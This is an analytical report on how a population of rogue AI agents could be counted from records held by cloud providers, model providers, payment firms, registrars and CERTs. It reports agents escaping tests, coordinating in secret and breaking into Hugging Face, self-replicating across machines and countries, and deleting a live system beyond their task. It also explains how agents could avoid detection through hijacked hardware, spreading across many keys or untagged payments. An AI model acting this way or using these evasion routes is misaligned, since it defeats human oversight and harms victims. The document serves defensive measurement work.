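# Counting rogue AI agents when the evidence is split among cloud providers, payment firms, registrars and CERTs

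## What it would mean to count rogue AI agents

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands, opening web pages, sending files and sometimes spending money. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights. A program called the harness passes the model's output to other software and returns the results. Each running copy of an agent is an instance. A rogue agent acts outside the authority of its developer, the company that made it, and of its operator, the person or organisation that put it to work. The population is all the rogue instances running at a given time.

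An agent outside anyone's control would still need computing power, and probably money and an internet address, so it would leave traces with cloud providers, payment firms and the registrars that sell domain names. Some of its victims would complain to a national computer emergency response team (CERT), which receives incident reports and issues warnings. Each of these holders, meaning organisations whose records may include rogue agents, has part of the evidence. Before anyone can combine it into a population time series (estimates made at regular intervals so that one month can be compared with the next), someone has to decide what "rogue" covers and what to count.

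The word "rogue" has critics. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, objected that the agents in the incidents of summer 2026 "did exactly what they were trained to do" and blamed lax security. His objection is compatible with a definition based on whether an agent had authority to act. An agent that breaks into a company to get a better score on its developer's test is pursuing a goal that people gave it, but it still has no permission to break in.

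It can be hard to tell whether an agent acted within its authority. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, describe a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025 and decided to delete and rebuild the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. In their view, the agent was working as designed. One provider might log that event as a rogue agent and another as a careless permission setting, so a count needs a written rule for such cases.

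### Three cases

An agent may misbehave while it runs on machines its developer or a tester controls. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one security exercise 122 times. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that made unsanctioned contact with one another in July 2026, about 700 of which attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In December 2025, scientists with links to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely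 theoretical,' study finds*.

In this case one organisation usually has logs of the runs and can end them, so counting is feasible but laborious. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models independently, spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used about $400,000 worth of AI processing to analyse some 1,300 transcripts.

Criminals and state hackers also use agents. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) describe a campaign that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, detected in September 2025. A group that Anthropic assessed as Chinese state-sponsored used the company's coding agent to target about thirty organisations, and the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The agent broke its developer's rules but obeyed its operator, so it falls outside the strict definition. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also cite an attack in which intruders hijacked agents the victims were running,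 and those agents did act against both developer and operator.

A hired agent, a hijacked one and one that no human controls could all produce much the same billing record. Unless the count lists agents under criminal control separately, ordinary shifts in cybercrime will change the total.

The remaining case is the self-sustaining agent, which obtains its own computing power and money. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told Gulf News that once an agent runs on outside hardware, its developer can no longer switch it off. The hardware's owner, he said, either takes the agent's money or does not know it is there.

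Nobody has confirmed an agent of this kind. Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed real-world loss of control in June 2026, before the July incidents became public. Sourbut (2026) knew of those incidents in October and still classed full escape as hypothetical in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*. Bollinger and colleagues also found that no single institution combines the network, financial and procurement evidence that might reveal such an agent, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none exist.

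### How close agents are to sustaining themselves

AISI's *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests, divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, installing them on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and staying on those machines outside human control. The best model at the time scored above 50 per cent on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when given ten attempts at each task. Every model failed a simulated version of the identity checks that financial firms run. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the success rate on its self-replication tests at 5 per cent in 2023 and 60 per cent in 2025, and reported no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

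RepliBench scored the steps separately. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them together by instructing agents to break into a vulnerable server and leave a working copy of a model on it. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent. Both were copying another model's weights because they cannot access their own. Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download, copied itself in 33 per cent of runs. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. Within 2 hours 41 minutes it had spread through the United States and Finland to India, with each copy launching the next, and the researchers stopped it there.

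In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, offensive security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly gave two reasons for calm. The targets were poorly defended, and moving 100 gigabytes of weights to each new host would be very noticeable on a monitored network. The first reason is now much weaker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, where an older model had failed every time. The second reason still stands, because that network had automated protection but no security staff watching it, and the task of gaining control of it didn't involve copying weights.

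A smaller model is less conspicuous and can run on cheaper hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether models could spread across household and office devices in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. A model with 9 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) got itself running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them, while stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, expected small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 and thought such replicators might double in number every few days. According to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*, Anthropic stressed that it had not shown a rogue AI spreading across real household devices.

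So agents are largely able to copy themselves, at least against weak targets. Air and colleagues measured this capability but did not test whether agents would copy themselves unasked. Their agents also didn't have to earn money, because they took over the machines they ran on. An agent running on hijacked hardware needs no cloud account and makes no payments, so a count based on accounts and payments could miss it.

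### What to count

Suppose one set of weights runs as 500 instances on 20 cloud accounts, and all the instances take assignments from one coordinating agent. There are then at least four ways to count the rogue agents: by set of weights, by instance, by cloud account or by coordinated group.

| Unit | Count in the example | What could change the count while activity stays the same |
|---|---|---|
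| Set of weights | 1 | Someone retrains or alters the model |
| Coordinated group | 1 | The group splits, or merges with another |
| Account | 20 | Instances move to more or fewer accounts |
| Instance | 500 | The agent starts idle copies or short-lived helpers |

The July attack shows the same spread in real data. METR counted instances, treating each run as one agent, and got 1,200. There were two models, and about 95 per cent of the agents ran on one of them. The number of groups is harder to give. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. An analyst could defend counting the agents as one group or several.

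Counting machines is a poor substitute for counting any of these units. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* describes how Anthropic's researchers ran a single model across 15 cheap television boxes, so a tally of infected devices would have counted 15 where there was one. Counting machines can also produce too low a number, since one powerful server can run many agents at once. TechRadar also mentions agents that would use a commercial AI service instead of hosting a model. Hundreds of these could exist without any stolen copies of the weights.

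Weights may change from one copy to the next, so a lineage of models may have no fixed set of weights to count. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) showed that small models can copy and mutate their own weights and adapt under selection. For a large model, replicating by teaching its offspring remains technically and economically infeasible.

The instance is the best default unit because it tracks how much rogue activity is going on and because other units can be derived from it. If 500 instances carry account labels, they can also be counted as 20 accounts, but a count of accounts can't be converted back into instances. Counting instances requires a rule for helper agents. In the tests by Air and colleagues, the downloadable models started a second agent to do the copying, and a count might treat the pair as one instance or two. Either rule will work if every holder applies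 it. Publishing a count of coordinated groups alongside the instances would guard against a single agent inflating the total with idle copies.

### Running now, new this month, total so far

A population is a stock, the number of instances running at one moment. The number that started during a month is a flow. A cumulative total adds up everything anyone has ever recorded, and it can only rise. Stock and flow are connected:

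population at the end of the month = population at the start + instances started − instances stopped

In a steady state, the average number of rogue instances running at once (the stock) equals the rate at which new ones start multiplied by their average lifetime. If 300 start each month and each lasts three days, about 30 are running at any time. If each lasts two months, about 600 are. The same number of new cases each month can therefore leave few or many instances running, depending on how quickly somebody shuts them down.

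METR's 1,200 is a cumulative total over about five days; 533 agents were active around the start of the attack. AISI's 10 runs out of 122 is a rate of misbehaviour per run, which no one can convert into a population without knowing how many comparable runs take place elsewhere. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has gathered hundreds of incidents from published conversations with AI systems. Such collections are also cumulative, and they grow even when every agent they describe has long since stopped.

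### What defenders would do with a series

Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that policymakers lack an empirical basis for judging the threat from agents used in cyberattacks, and that quantifying and tracking it would require strong detection. For self-sustaining agents, it would be most urgent to know whether their numbers are rising or falling. A population that doubles every five days grows 64-fold in thirty, so monthly counts would come too late to guide a response, and defenders would want weekly ones. Monthly counts are adequate if the population is growing more slowly or shrinking.

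Repeated estimates of the number of running instances would also show whether a takedown had worked. Suppose that cloud providers close accounts and stop 495 of 500 instances. If the remaining five double every five days, there will be 500 again in about 33 days. The repeated estimates would reveal this recovery, but the number of closed accounts would not. If the survivors instead moved to a provider that takes no part in the count, the estimates would fall and stay low, and the defenders would wrongly conclude that the takedown had worked.

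### Four conditions for one series

What holders report differs from the population in two ways. Coverage is the share of the population that leaves records with the holders taking part. The detection rate is the share of those covered agents that the holders recognise as rogue. Leaving aside duplicates and false alarms:

reported number = population × coverage × detection rate

If there are 1,000 rogue instances, coverage is 50 per cent and the detection rate is 20 per cent, the evidence holders report 100. If better software raises the detection rate to 40 per cent, they report 200, although the number of agents is the same. An analyst can read a trend from reported numbers only if the product of coverage and detection rate stays constant, or if the analyst knows how it changed. To estimate the size of the population, the analyst needs to know the value of that product.

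1. Every holder uses the same unit in every period. A cloud provider that reports accounts and a CERT that reports incidents produce figures that no one can add together.
2. No agent counts twice. One instance may appear in a cloud provider's billing data, a registrar's customer file and a complaint to a CERT, and someone has to recognise the three records as one agent. Statisticians call this record linkage. Linking too freely causes the opposite error and merges separate agents into one.
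3. Coverage is known, at least approximately. METR drew 100 messages at random from the July attack, looked for the action behind each one, and concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. It could do so because OpenAI held nearly all the records. Across many companies there is no such master file to sample from.
4. Definitions and methods stay stable, and when they have to change, the analysts recalculate earlier months or measure the size of the break.

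The detection rate can change even when the methods stay the same, because the agents change too. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect the patterns that reveal attacking agents to last less time than those of conventional attacks. A detector left unchanged from January to June may therefore record fewer agents each month even while their number grows.

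## Which records cloud providers, payment firms, registrars and CERTs hold

The organisations that might notice a rogue agent keep records for their own purposes, such as billing customers or helping victims of an attack. A cloud provider files records by account, a bank by card, a registrar by domain name and a CERT by case number, and none of them files records by agent instance. These identifiers limit what each organisation can count, as do how quickly a record appears and how long it is kept.

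### Cloud and GPU-rental firms

A cloud provider rents out computers, including machines with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. It has records of the identity details each customer gave, how they pay, which machines they started, when and where, and how much computing power and network traffic those machines used. The account number links these records.

Some of these records appear within minutes, and others can take a day. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a logging service, CloudTrail, that records each request to start, change or delete a machine. AWS says the delay is typically about five minutes but doesn't guarantee it. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports that cost data can lag by up to 24 hours, and describes two cases where a card charge was the first warning anyone noticed.

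In one case, an operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and asked it to scan a hobbyist computer network. The agent rented five large servers and then submitted the same order repeatedly, duplicating everything. The operator found out a day later from a card charge of $6,531.30. Other network hobbyists thought a $5-a-month server could have done the work. In the other case, a three-person agency normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its access keys and ran up $14,000 in one day by using Claude models through AWS.

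How long the evidence lasts depends partly on the customer. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes a default record of the past 90 days that customers can search but not alter. The record is split by region, and customers have to save their own copies to keep a longer history. AWS's internal records are separate. If a rogue agent opened the account itself, the agent is the customer, and nobody outside AWS has any reason to look at the history.

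A provider can see that a rented GPU is busy, but it can't normally see which model is running or how many agents that model is serving unless it inspects the customer's machine. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that large deployments are noticeable because they consume so many resources. A population of agents spread over several providers wouldn't stand out in this way, since each provider would see only a modest customer. Smaller GPU-rental firms hold the same kinds of record, but some accept cryptocurrency, so they have no bank-checked cardholder identity for customers who pay that way.

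### Companies that sell access to models

Many agents use a model run by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and send it each request through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. Whoever runs the model can see its inputs and outputs, as Chan and colleagues note. These companies therefore have the most detailed evidence of any holder, including an agent's instructions and plans. They file it under an API key, which works like a password for software, and under the organisation that owns the key.

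One API key can serve any number of instances. An agent can also start other agents, and Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no method for determining when one had done so. A provider may therefore have complete transcripts and still not know how many agents produced them.

OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, with exceptions for legal and other reasons. These logs may include prompts, responses and the output of classifiers, which are programs that sort text by type of risk. Some business customers have a zero-retention arrangement, under which OpenAI doesn't store this content. OpenAI says it still keeps a separate audit log of administrative changes for these customers, including the creation of API keys. That log would show that an agent's key existed but not what the agent did with it.

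Providers have changed their retention rules several times in 2026. In June, Anthropic required at least 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, even when customers reached them through another company's platform. It argued that it could detect some misuse, such as state-sponsored espionage, only by analysing many requests together. In August, OpenAI began testing a system that would look for patterns across related requests and send the company only a narrow safety signal (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). In September, Anthropic backed away from its requirement for business customers after they objected (Willing, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, 2026). The company said a new system would eventually combine zero retention with monitoring for misuse.

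If these systems work as described, providers will still be able to spot suspicious accounts. But an analyst who learns of a new warning sign in August won't be able to search June's transcripts for it. Providers keep records longest for activity they have already flagged. On its consumer plans, Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

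A model provider also has no record of requests to a competitor's model. When a cloud company resells the provider's own model, as in the $14,000 case, the cloud company holds the billing records.

### Card networks, processors and banks

Several firms handle a single card payment. The bank that issued the card can identify the cardholder. The merchant's bank and payment processor can identify the merchant, and a network such as Mastercard passes messages between the two sides. All these firms share the card number (or a token that stands in for it), the amount, the time and the merchant's name. Banks generally keep transaction records for years, partly because laws against money laundering require it, so this evidence will often outlast the cloud provider's.

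A payment firm's record is also much less detailed than a cloud provider's. In the $6,531.30 case, the bank would have seen one payment to AWS, but the card record would not have shown that the money went on five servers or that an agent had chosen them. When a thief uses a card, the cardholder may not dispute the charge until the monthly statement arrives, and the dispute shows that the card was stolen but not who or what used it.

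Payment firms look for unusual behaviour, but this works badly for agents. *Pioneering Agentic Payments Technology to Power Commerce in the Age of AI*, by three Mastercard executives (Reiskind, McWaters and Vale, 2025), explains that fraud systems learn from human habits, so purchases at odd hours, from several countries or in quick succession look suspicious. A legitimate shopping agent may buy in all of these ways. Some agents also type a customer's card details into an ordinary checkout page, and the merchant may never realise that an agent made the purchase.

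Bollinger and colleagues found little research on what a rogue agent's finances would look like and caution against assuming it would buy its computing power.

### Cryptocurrency exchanges and stablecoin issuers

Cryptocurrency payments, by contrast, are recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read and nobody can edit unnoticed. A payment appears within seconds or minutes and stays there permanently, with the amount and the addresses of sender and recipient. But an address is a pseudonym. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, explain that creating one requires only a pair of cryptographic keys, and that one person can create many.

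Cryptocurrency can be linked to names where it connects to the ordinary financial system. An exchange that swaps it for dollars can check customers' identities, and so can a custodial wallet service, which holds the keys on a customer's behalf. An exchange that makes these checks knows who moved money in or out. Once the money leaves for an outside wallet, the exchange can follow it on the public ledger but can't tell who controls the addresses it reaches.

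Stablecoin issuers are in a similar position. They can watch every transfer of their tokens, which are designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. They know the identity of the customers who buy tokens from them or redeem them, but not of everyone who holds them in between. One of the experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed warned that analysts could easily overestimate what blockchain records reveal about a particular agent.

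### Registrars and registries

An agent that runs a website or sends email from its own address needs a domain name. The registrar holds the customer's contact details, login history and payment record. The registry for an ending such as .com keeps the master list, which shows each name's registration date, its registrar and the servers that direct visitors to the site. New names appear on this list quickly. Public lookup services show part of the record but usually hide personal details, so only the registrar can readily see that one customer bought several names.

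ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, requires registrars to keep registration data for some time after a registration ends. Records that remain after an agent is shut down are a bigger problem for a count than records that disappear. Registrations usually run for at least a year, so a domain that an agent registers in January may still be registered in December even if the agent is shut down in February. Counting registered names therefore gives a figure closer to the cumulative total of agents than to the number currently running.

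Investigators outside these companies have a few sources of their own. Bollinger and colleagues mention archives of which domain names have pointed to which machines, and public logs of the certificates that websites use for encryption. A machine learning engineer told them that agents may also have recognisable habits, such as favouring certain domain names or cloud providers, or putting stray emojis in automated status messages. Bollinger and colleagues thought the emoji evidence too thin to justify much investment. A legitimate agent built on the same model would probably have the same habits, so these habits could help show that an agent had set up a site but not that the agent was rogue.

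Many agents will not appear here at all. An agent can work without a domain, and a hundred agents can share one.

### National CERTs

A CERT relies on reports from victims, security companies and foreign CERTs. It files each report under a case number, along with any network addresses, domains or suspicious files involved. Reports may arrive hours or months after an attack. Many victims never send one, and several reports may describe the same agent.

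Even a prompt report may not say whether the attack involved AI, which is the detail that matters most for this count. A cybersecurity practitioner told Bollinger and colleagues that the teams who defend company networks don't currently track this, because it makes no difference to stopping the attack. A CERT could therefore already hold reports about rogue agents that it has filed as ordinary break-ins.

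CERTs still matter because victims can encounter agents that no company is watching. Bollinger and colleagues write that when an agent runs on its operator's own hardware, a report from someone it dealt with may be the only outside evidence that it exists. They were discussing public databases of AI incidents, but the point applies equally to CERTs.

Bollinger and colleagues also suggest that a victim might find a repaired weakness, because a rogue agent that broke into a machine would probably fix the flaw it had used so that other intruders couldn't follow. Criminals have long done the same to keep rivals away, so this clue would not separate an agent from a criminal gang. The researchers' claim that human attackers have no direct equivalent is therefore too strong.

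### How hosting changes what anyone can see

Each of these holders sees a larger share of some kinds of agent than of others. That share depends heavily on where the agent runs and where its model runs. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish four arrangements, which can overlap.

| Arrangement | Where it runs | Who has the fullest records | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-hosted enterprise agent | In an environment the organisation manages, using a model it reaches through an API | The model provider and the organisation | Almost nothing, unless records leak |
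| Agent embedded in a software service | Inside a vendor's product, which may serve hundreds of clients | The vendor | The vendor's general security and any published list of software components |
| Hybrid agent | On a local machine, while the model runs at a provider | The machine's owner for actions, the model provider for requests | Connections to the provider's known addresses |
| Fully local agent | On hardware the operator controls, including the model | The operator | Close to nothing, apart from traces in public code |

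An agent embedded in a software service could misbehave across many organisations at once. Each client sees only what happens in its own organisation, and only the vendor can compare activity across clients. Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that the vendor has no obligation to disclose what it finds. A count that left out software vendors could therefore miss such cases even if every cloud provider took part.

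Bollinger and colleagues also sort the evidence into three tiers by how hard it is to obtain. Open traces are available to anyone, for example in public code repositories or incident databases. Semi-open traces require access to a platform or a network. Closed traces require internal access, legal process or physical access to the machine. The traces become more detailed as access gets harder. Most of the records described above are closed. The main exceptions are blockchains and parts of the domain registries.

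The tiers describe evidence that could exist, but such evidence does not always survive. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that the technical papers behind the tiers explain what evidence agents can produce, but not what proportion of it anyone keeps or how soon it disappears.

An agent that runs a downloaded or stolen model on rented cloud machines doesn't fit neatly into the table. Like a local agent, it sends no requests to a model provider, but it has a cloud account, a bill and a history of GPU use. If it is self-sustaining, the cloud provider may be the only company with much evidence of it. If it moves to hijacked hardware, its own account shows no further activity, and any trace it still leaves is in the records of the machine's owner.

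### Watching the traffic to model providers

Bollinger and colleagues argue that connections to AI model providers are an especially good place to look for rogue agents. A cybersecurity director told them that watching these connections is "the single most reliable detection strategy available today." The director said that a standard setup for the most capable models takes at least 8 to 16 GPUs, and that some designs need 72 or more. Few organisations run such systems, so an agent that relies on one of these models must send every step of its reasoning to one of a small number of providers. Someone watching connections to those providers' addresses could notice it.

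The argument is strong for hybrid agents, which can't work without those connections. Another interviewee expected the concentration to increase because computer memory had tripled in price between 2024 and early 2026, making powerful home machines less affordable.

A network operator can see that a machine contacted Anthropic or OpenAI, but encryption hides what it sent. The model provider can read the request if its retention arrangement allows it. Bollinger and colleagues say that outsiders could monitor this traffic without privileged access, but they rate the feasibility as only medium. An outsider would still need a position on the network, or data from someone who has one.

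Legitimate traffic looks much the same, because software developers connect to these addresses all day. Bollinger and colleagues therefore accept that volume alone is not a reliable signal and that only unusual scale or timing would stand out. Their figures suggest that one agent could easily go unnoticed. A very active agent might generate 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) a day, at a cost of around $75. A hundred such agents sharing one key would spend $7,500 a day and might attract attention, but if each had its own key, each would look like a moderately busy developer.

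Anyone can download and run open-weight models without contacting a provider. Some of the interviewees thought these models posed little threat for now. One described the reasoning of models that run on consumer hardware costing less than $5,000 as "extremely limited." The self-replication tests by Air and colleagues and by Zhou and Freeman already suggest that this assessment is too optimistic.

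An agent can rent the 8 or 16 GPUs it needs to run a large open-weight model. It would then be a customer of a cloud company, but not necessarily of a company that sells access to a model. Bollinger and colleagues use "inference provider" and "cloud provider" almost interchangeably, but monitoring only model APIs would miss an agent that appears in a GPU-rental firm's customer records.

Model providers are still worth including in a count because they have the best evidence about the agents that use their models. But their figures can't represent the rest of the population, and would fall whenever rogue agents switched from commercial models to open-weight ones.

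### Telling agents from people

A software engineer who builds AI products raised a more basic objection. Agents increasingly use the same devices, browsers and services as people, the engineer told Bollinger and colleagues, and "it will be futile to try and determine the differences between them." An agent working on someone's laptop leaves the same network traces as its owner. The engineer advised treating agents like human intruders and using the same security methods against both.

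An AI security engineer similarly warned that security teams had spent years trying to flag strange behaviour on servers and in browsers automatically, and "we never really succeeded at that." Lists of known attack patterns that people compiled had worked better. Nobody has such a list for self-sustaining rogue agents, because nobody has confirmed a case to learn from.

The rarity of rogue agents makes this harder still. Suppose that a cloud provider has a million accounts, of which 30 belong to rogue agents. Its detector catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the others. That sounds accurate, but the result is 27 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones:

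27 ÷ (27 + 1,000) ≈ 2.6 per cent

Fewer than 3 in 100 flagged accounts would be rogue. The provider could investigate each one, but a count of alarms would mostly measure innocent customers' behaviour. If those customers began using more agents of their own, false alarms could rise and be mistaken for growth in the rogue population.

The interviewees trusted clues in what agents produce more than clues in their traffic. They pointed to work far more thorough than the task required, and to sophisticated methods applied to trivial goals. A model provider reading transcripts or a victim examining an attack can use these clues, but a bank or registrar has no access to them.

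The objection is strong against any plan to spot agents from network traffic or billing data alone. A count is still possible because a holder may have other evidence, but the objection limits the labels the holder can honestly use. Calling something a "rogue agent" means claiming both that an AI agent is acting and that it has no authority to do so. An account record may support neither claim and show only that someone used a stolen card or broke the provider's rules.

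In both AWS cases, the customer suddenly owed thousands of dollars. In one, an agent was using access its operator had given it, while in the other, thieves were using stolen keys, possibly with an agent's help. An analyst couldn't tell from the bill alone whether either case involved a rogue agent, and would need to hear from the account's owner or see what the software was doing.

So a holder should record separately whether the account broke the rules, whether there is evidence of an AI agent, and whether anyone had authorised the activity, with "unknown" allowed as an answer to each. Most accounts would probably start with two unknowns, which later evidence from a model provider or a victim could fill in. A single box marked "rogue" would hide these differences, and each company would tick it on different grounds.

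### Payment systems built for agents

Payment companies have a commercial reason to solve part of this problem, because they don't want to reject honest agents as fraudsters. Since 2025 they have introduced systems that let an agent identify itself as an agent when it pays.

An agent must register before using Mastercard's version, Agent Pay, and Mastercard issues a token that identifies the agent and links it to a particular customer. Mastercard said it planned to make Agent Pay available to every US cardholder by mid-November 2025. In January, Mastercard (2026) announced Australia's first such purchases, in which a customer's agent bought cinema tickets with a debit card. The card's issuer, the merchant's bank and the merchant could all see that an agent had paid.

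Google and a group of partners developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which attaches a signed digital statement called a Payment Mandate to a purchase. A user can set limits in advance, such as a budget, and let the agent buy something later on its own. The mandate indicates that an agent was involved and whether a person was present. According to PayPal, this information is sent with the request for approval, so the card's issuer and the network receive it without changing how payments flow. More recent AP2 documentation also lists the merchant's payment processor as a recipient.

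Both systems tag a transaction as an agent's only if the agent takes part, and a rogue agent would have good reason to use an ordinary checkout page instead. An untagged payment could therefore come from a person, a legitimate agent that fills in forms, or a rogue one. Even an agent whose payments are tagged might exceed its instructions while staying within its spending limits. The tags may still help indirectly, because a bank that recognises registered agents can set aside their odd-looking purchases and spend more time on other unusual payments.

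A third system, x402, uses stablecoins, and its public record omits the tag. When an agent requests a paid service, the website returns a price. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer USDC, a dollar stablecoin, and a company called a facilitator submits it to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee. The steps that make this an x402 payment happen off the blockchain, so the public record shows only an ordinary authorised transfer. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes this transfer as indistinguishable from any other of its type.

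That makes x402 a useful trial of counting agents from payments, since all the data are public. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to measure all x402 activity on a blockchain called Base over 280 days. To identify the payments, they kept only transfers submitted by 30 known facilitators. They found 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million, from 491,587 wallets. Without the facilitator rule, they would have counted only slightly more transfers, 140.3 million, but the total value would have been $772 million, more than 17 times as high.

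The number of wallets was a poor guide to the number of independent agents or parties behind them. Half of the payments came from 112 wallets. When Ling and colleagues grouped wallets that shared a source of money or had other telltale links, three operators accounted for half of the payments. About 85 per cent of all payments stayed within such a group or went from a wallet to itself.

The usual signs of fake payments didn't help much either. Investigators normally suspect wallets that pay identical small amounts at regular intervals, or that all receive money from one source. But legitimate agents may also pay a fixed fraction of a cent for each request, and a company may fund thousands of them from one account. Ling and colleagues relied mainly on whether money ever reached anyone outside the group. They could show that at least 21 per cent of the payments were fictitious, but not that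 any particular payment was genuine, so they could only estimate the value of genuine commerce at between about $188,000 and $20.3 million.

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) measured the same system with a different scope, using a list of 21 facilitators, and counted 16,892 buyers on Base, compared with Ling and colleagues' 491,587 paying wallets. The two counts differ twenty-nine-fold even though both draw on a public ledger, so counts from private companies with unpublished methods could easily differ even more.

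An agent, or a person with an interest in alarming the public, could also deliberately distort the payment records by creating many wallets and payments for very little money. Ling and colleagues estimated that the fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000, and facilitators had paid them.

### One population, seen from each holder

Suppose that 120 rogue instances of an open-weight model are running on rented machines. They use 30 accounts at three cloud providers: 60 instances at Cloud A, 40 at Cloud B and 20 at Cloud C. Twelve cards pay for the accounts at A and B, and five cryptocurrency wallets pay for those at C. The instances use 18 domains from four registrars. Their victims have sent nine reports to three national CERTs.

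Suppose also, generously, that every holder recognises all of its own records as belonging to rogue agents.

| Holder | What it would count | Why the number is not 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud A | 12 accounts | They contain 60 instances, and the rest run elsewhere |
| Cloud B | 10 accounts | They contain 40 instances |
| Cloud C | 8 accounts | They contain 20 instances |
| Two card networks | 8 cards and 4 cards | A card can pay for several accounts, and Cloud C's accounts use none |
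| Stablecoin issuer | 5 wallets | The wallets pay only for Cloud C |
| Cryptocurrency exchange | 2 customers | Only two of the wallets received money from it |
| Four registrars | 7, 5, 4 and 2 domains | Some instances share a domain and others have none |
| Three CERTs | 5, 3 and 1 reports | Most victims didn't notice or didn't report, and two reports describe the same attack |
| Model providers | 0 | The agents run their own copy of a model |

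Cloud A could count 60 instances, the most of any single holder, but only by looking inside its customers' machines. If all three clouds did this, their counts would add up to 120, because each instance runs in one place at a time. No combination of the other holders could produce that total. The accounts, cards, wallets, domains and reports add up to 74, but that sum mixes different kinds of record and doesn't count any one thing.

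Accounts are easier to see than instances, but counting them doesn't give a reliable estimate of instances, because the number of instances per account varies by provider. Applying Cloud A's ratio of five instances per account to all 30 accounts gives 150 instances, while Cloud C's ratio of two and a half gives 75. The true average is four, but calculating it requires instance counts from all three providers.

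The number of records can also change independently of the population. If the agents doubled to 240 instances on the same accounts, the number of cards, wallets and domains might not change. If a bank blocked the 12 cards and the agents replaced each with two new ones, the payment firms would count 24 new cards the following month while the population stayed at 120.

Each holder could also report the same instance under a different month. Suppose an instance starts on 28 June. The cloud provider logs it within minutes, the card charge appears in July, and a victim contacts a CERT in August. If the CERT waits until October to ask about the account, the 90 days of history that AWS keeps by default will no longer cover the instance's start.

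## Who saw which agents in the 2026 incidents

During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each disclosed that agents in training or testing had got into other organisations' systems without permission. Several of the parties have since published what they knew and when, so these incidents offer evidence of who notices rogue agents. The agents involved should also be easy to count, since the developer or a hired tester usually had the logs.

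### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem for nearly eight weeks before they understood how they were connected. According to OpenAI's technical report on the attack, agents that the company meant to keep apart started leaving notes for one another on an internal server in May. A team noticed some of this around 26 May. On 27 June, a security tool flagged scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found signs that agents had taken administrator control of the server. They took the server offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew of, and testing resumed two days later. The leaders of incident response still did not know about the agents' message board or see why it mattered.

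Between 11 and 13 July, agents got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data. On 19 July, another alarm led OpenAI's staff to a misbehaving test run. At first they had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their incidents on 20 July by comparing records. OpenAI had found Hugging Face login details among files that its agents kept in an account at an outside storage company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins after its break-in, and its investigators had come across the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Until then, anyone adding up the two companies' reports would have counted two incidents. The companies could match their records because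 both had kept exact identifiers and shared them quickly, which a bank or a CERT working from a written summary could not have done.

Other companies held smaller pieces of the evidence. The agents used one customer account at the storage company from 9 to 13 July. Modal, which rents out computing power, was hosting a customer's application that an agent took over and used as a launchpad. Modal's chief technology officer said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that its platform "was not compromised in any way" and that the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet. Modal could therefore truthfully report no breaches of its platform for July, even though a rogue agent had run code on its machines.

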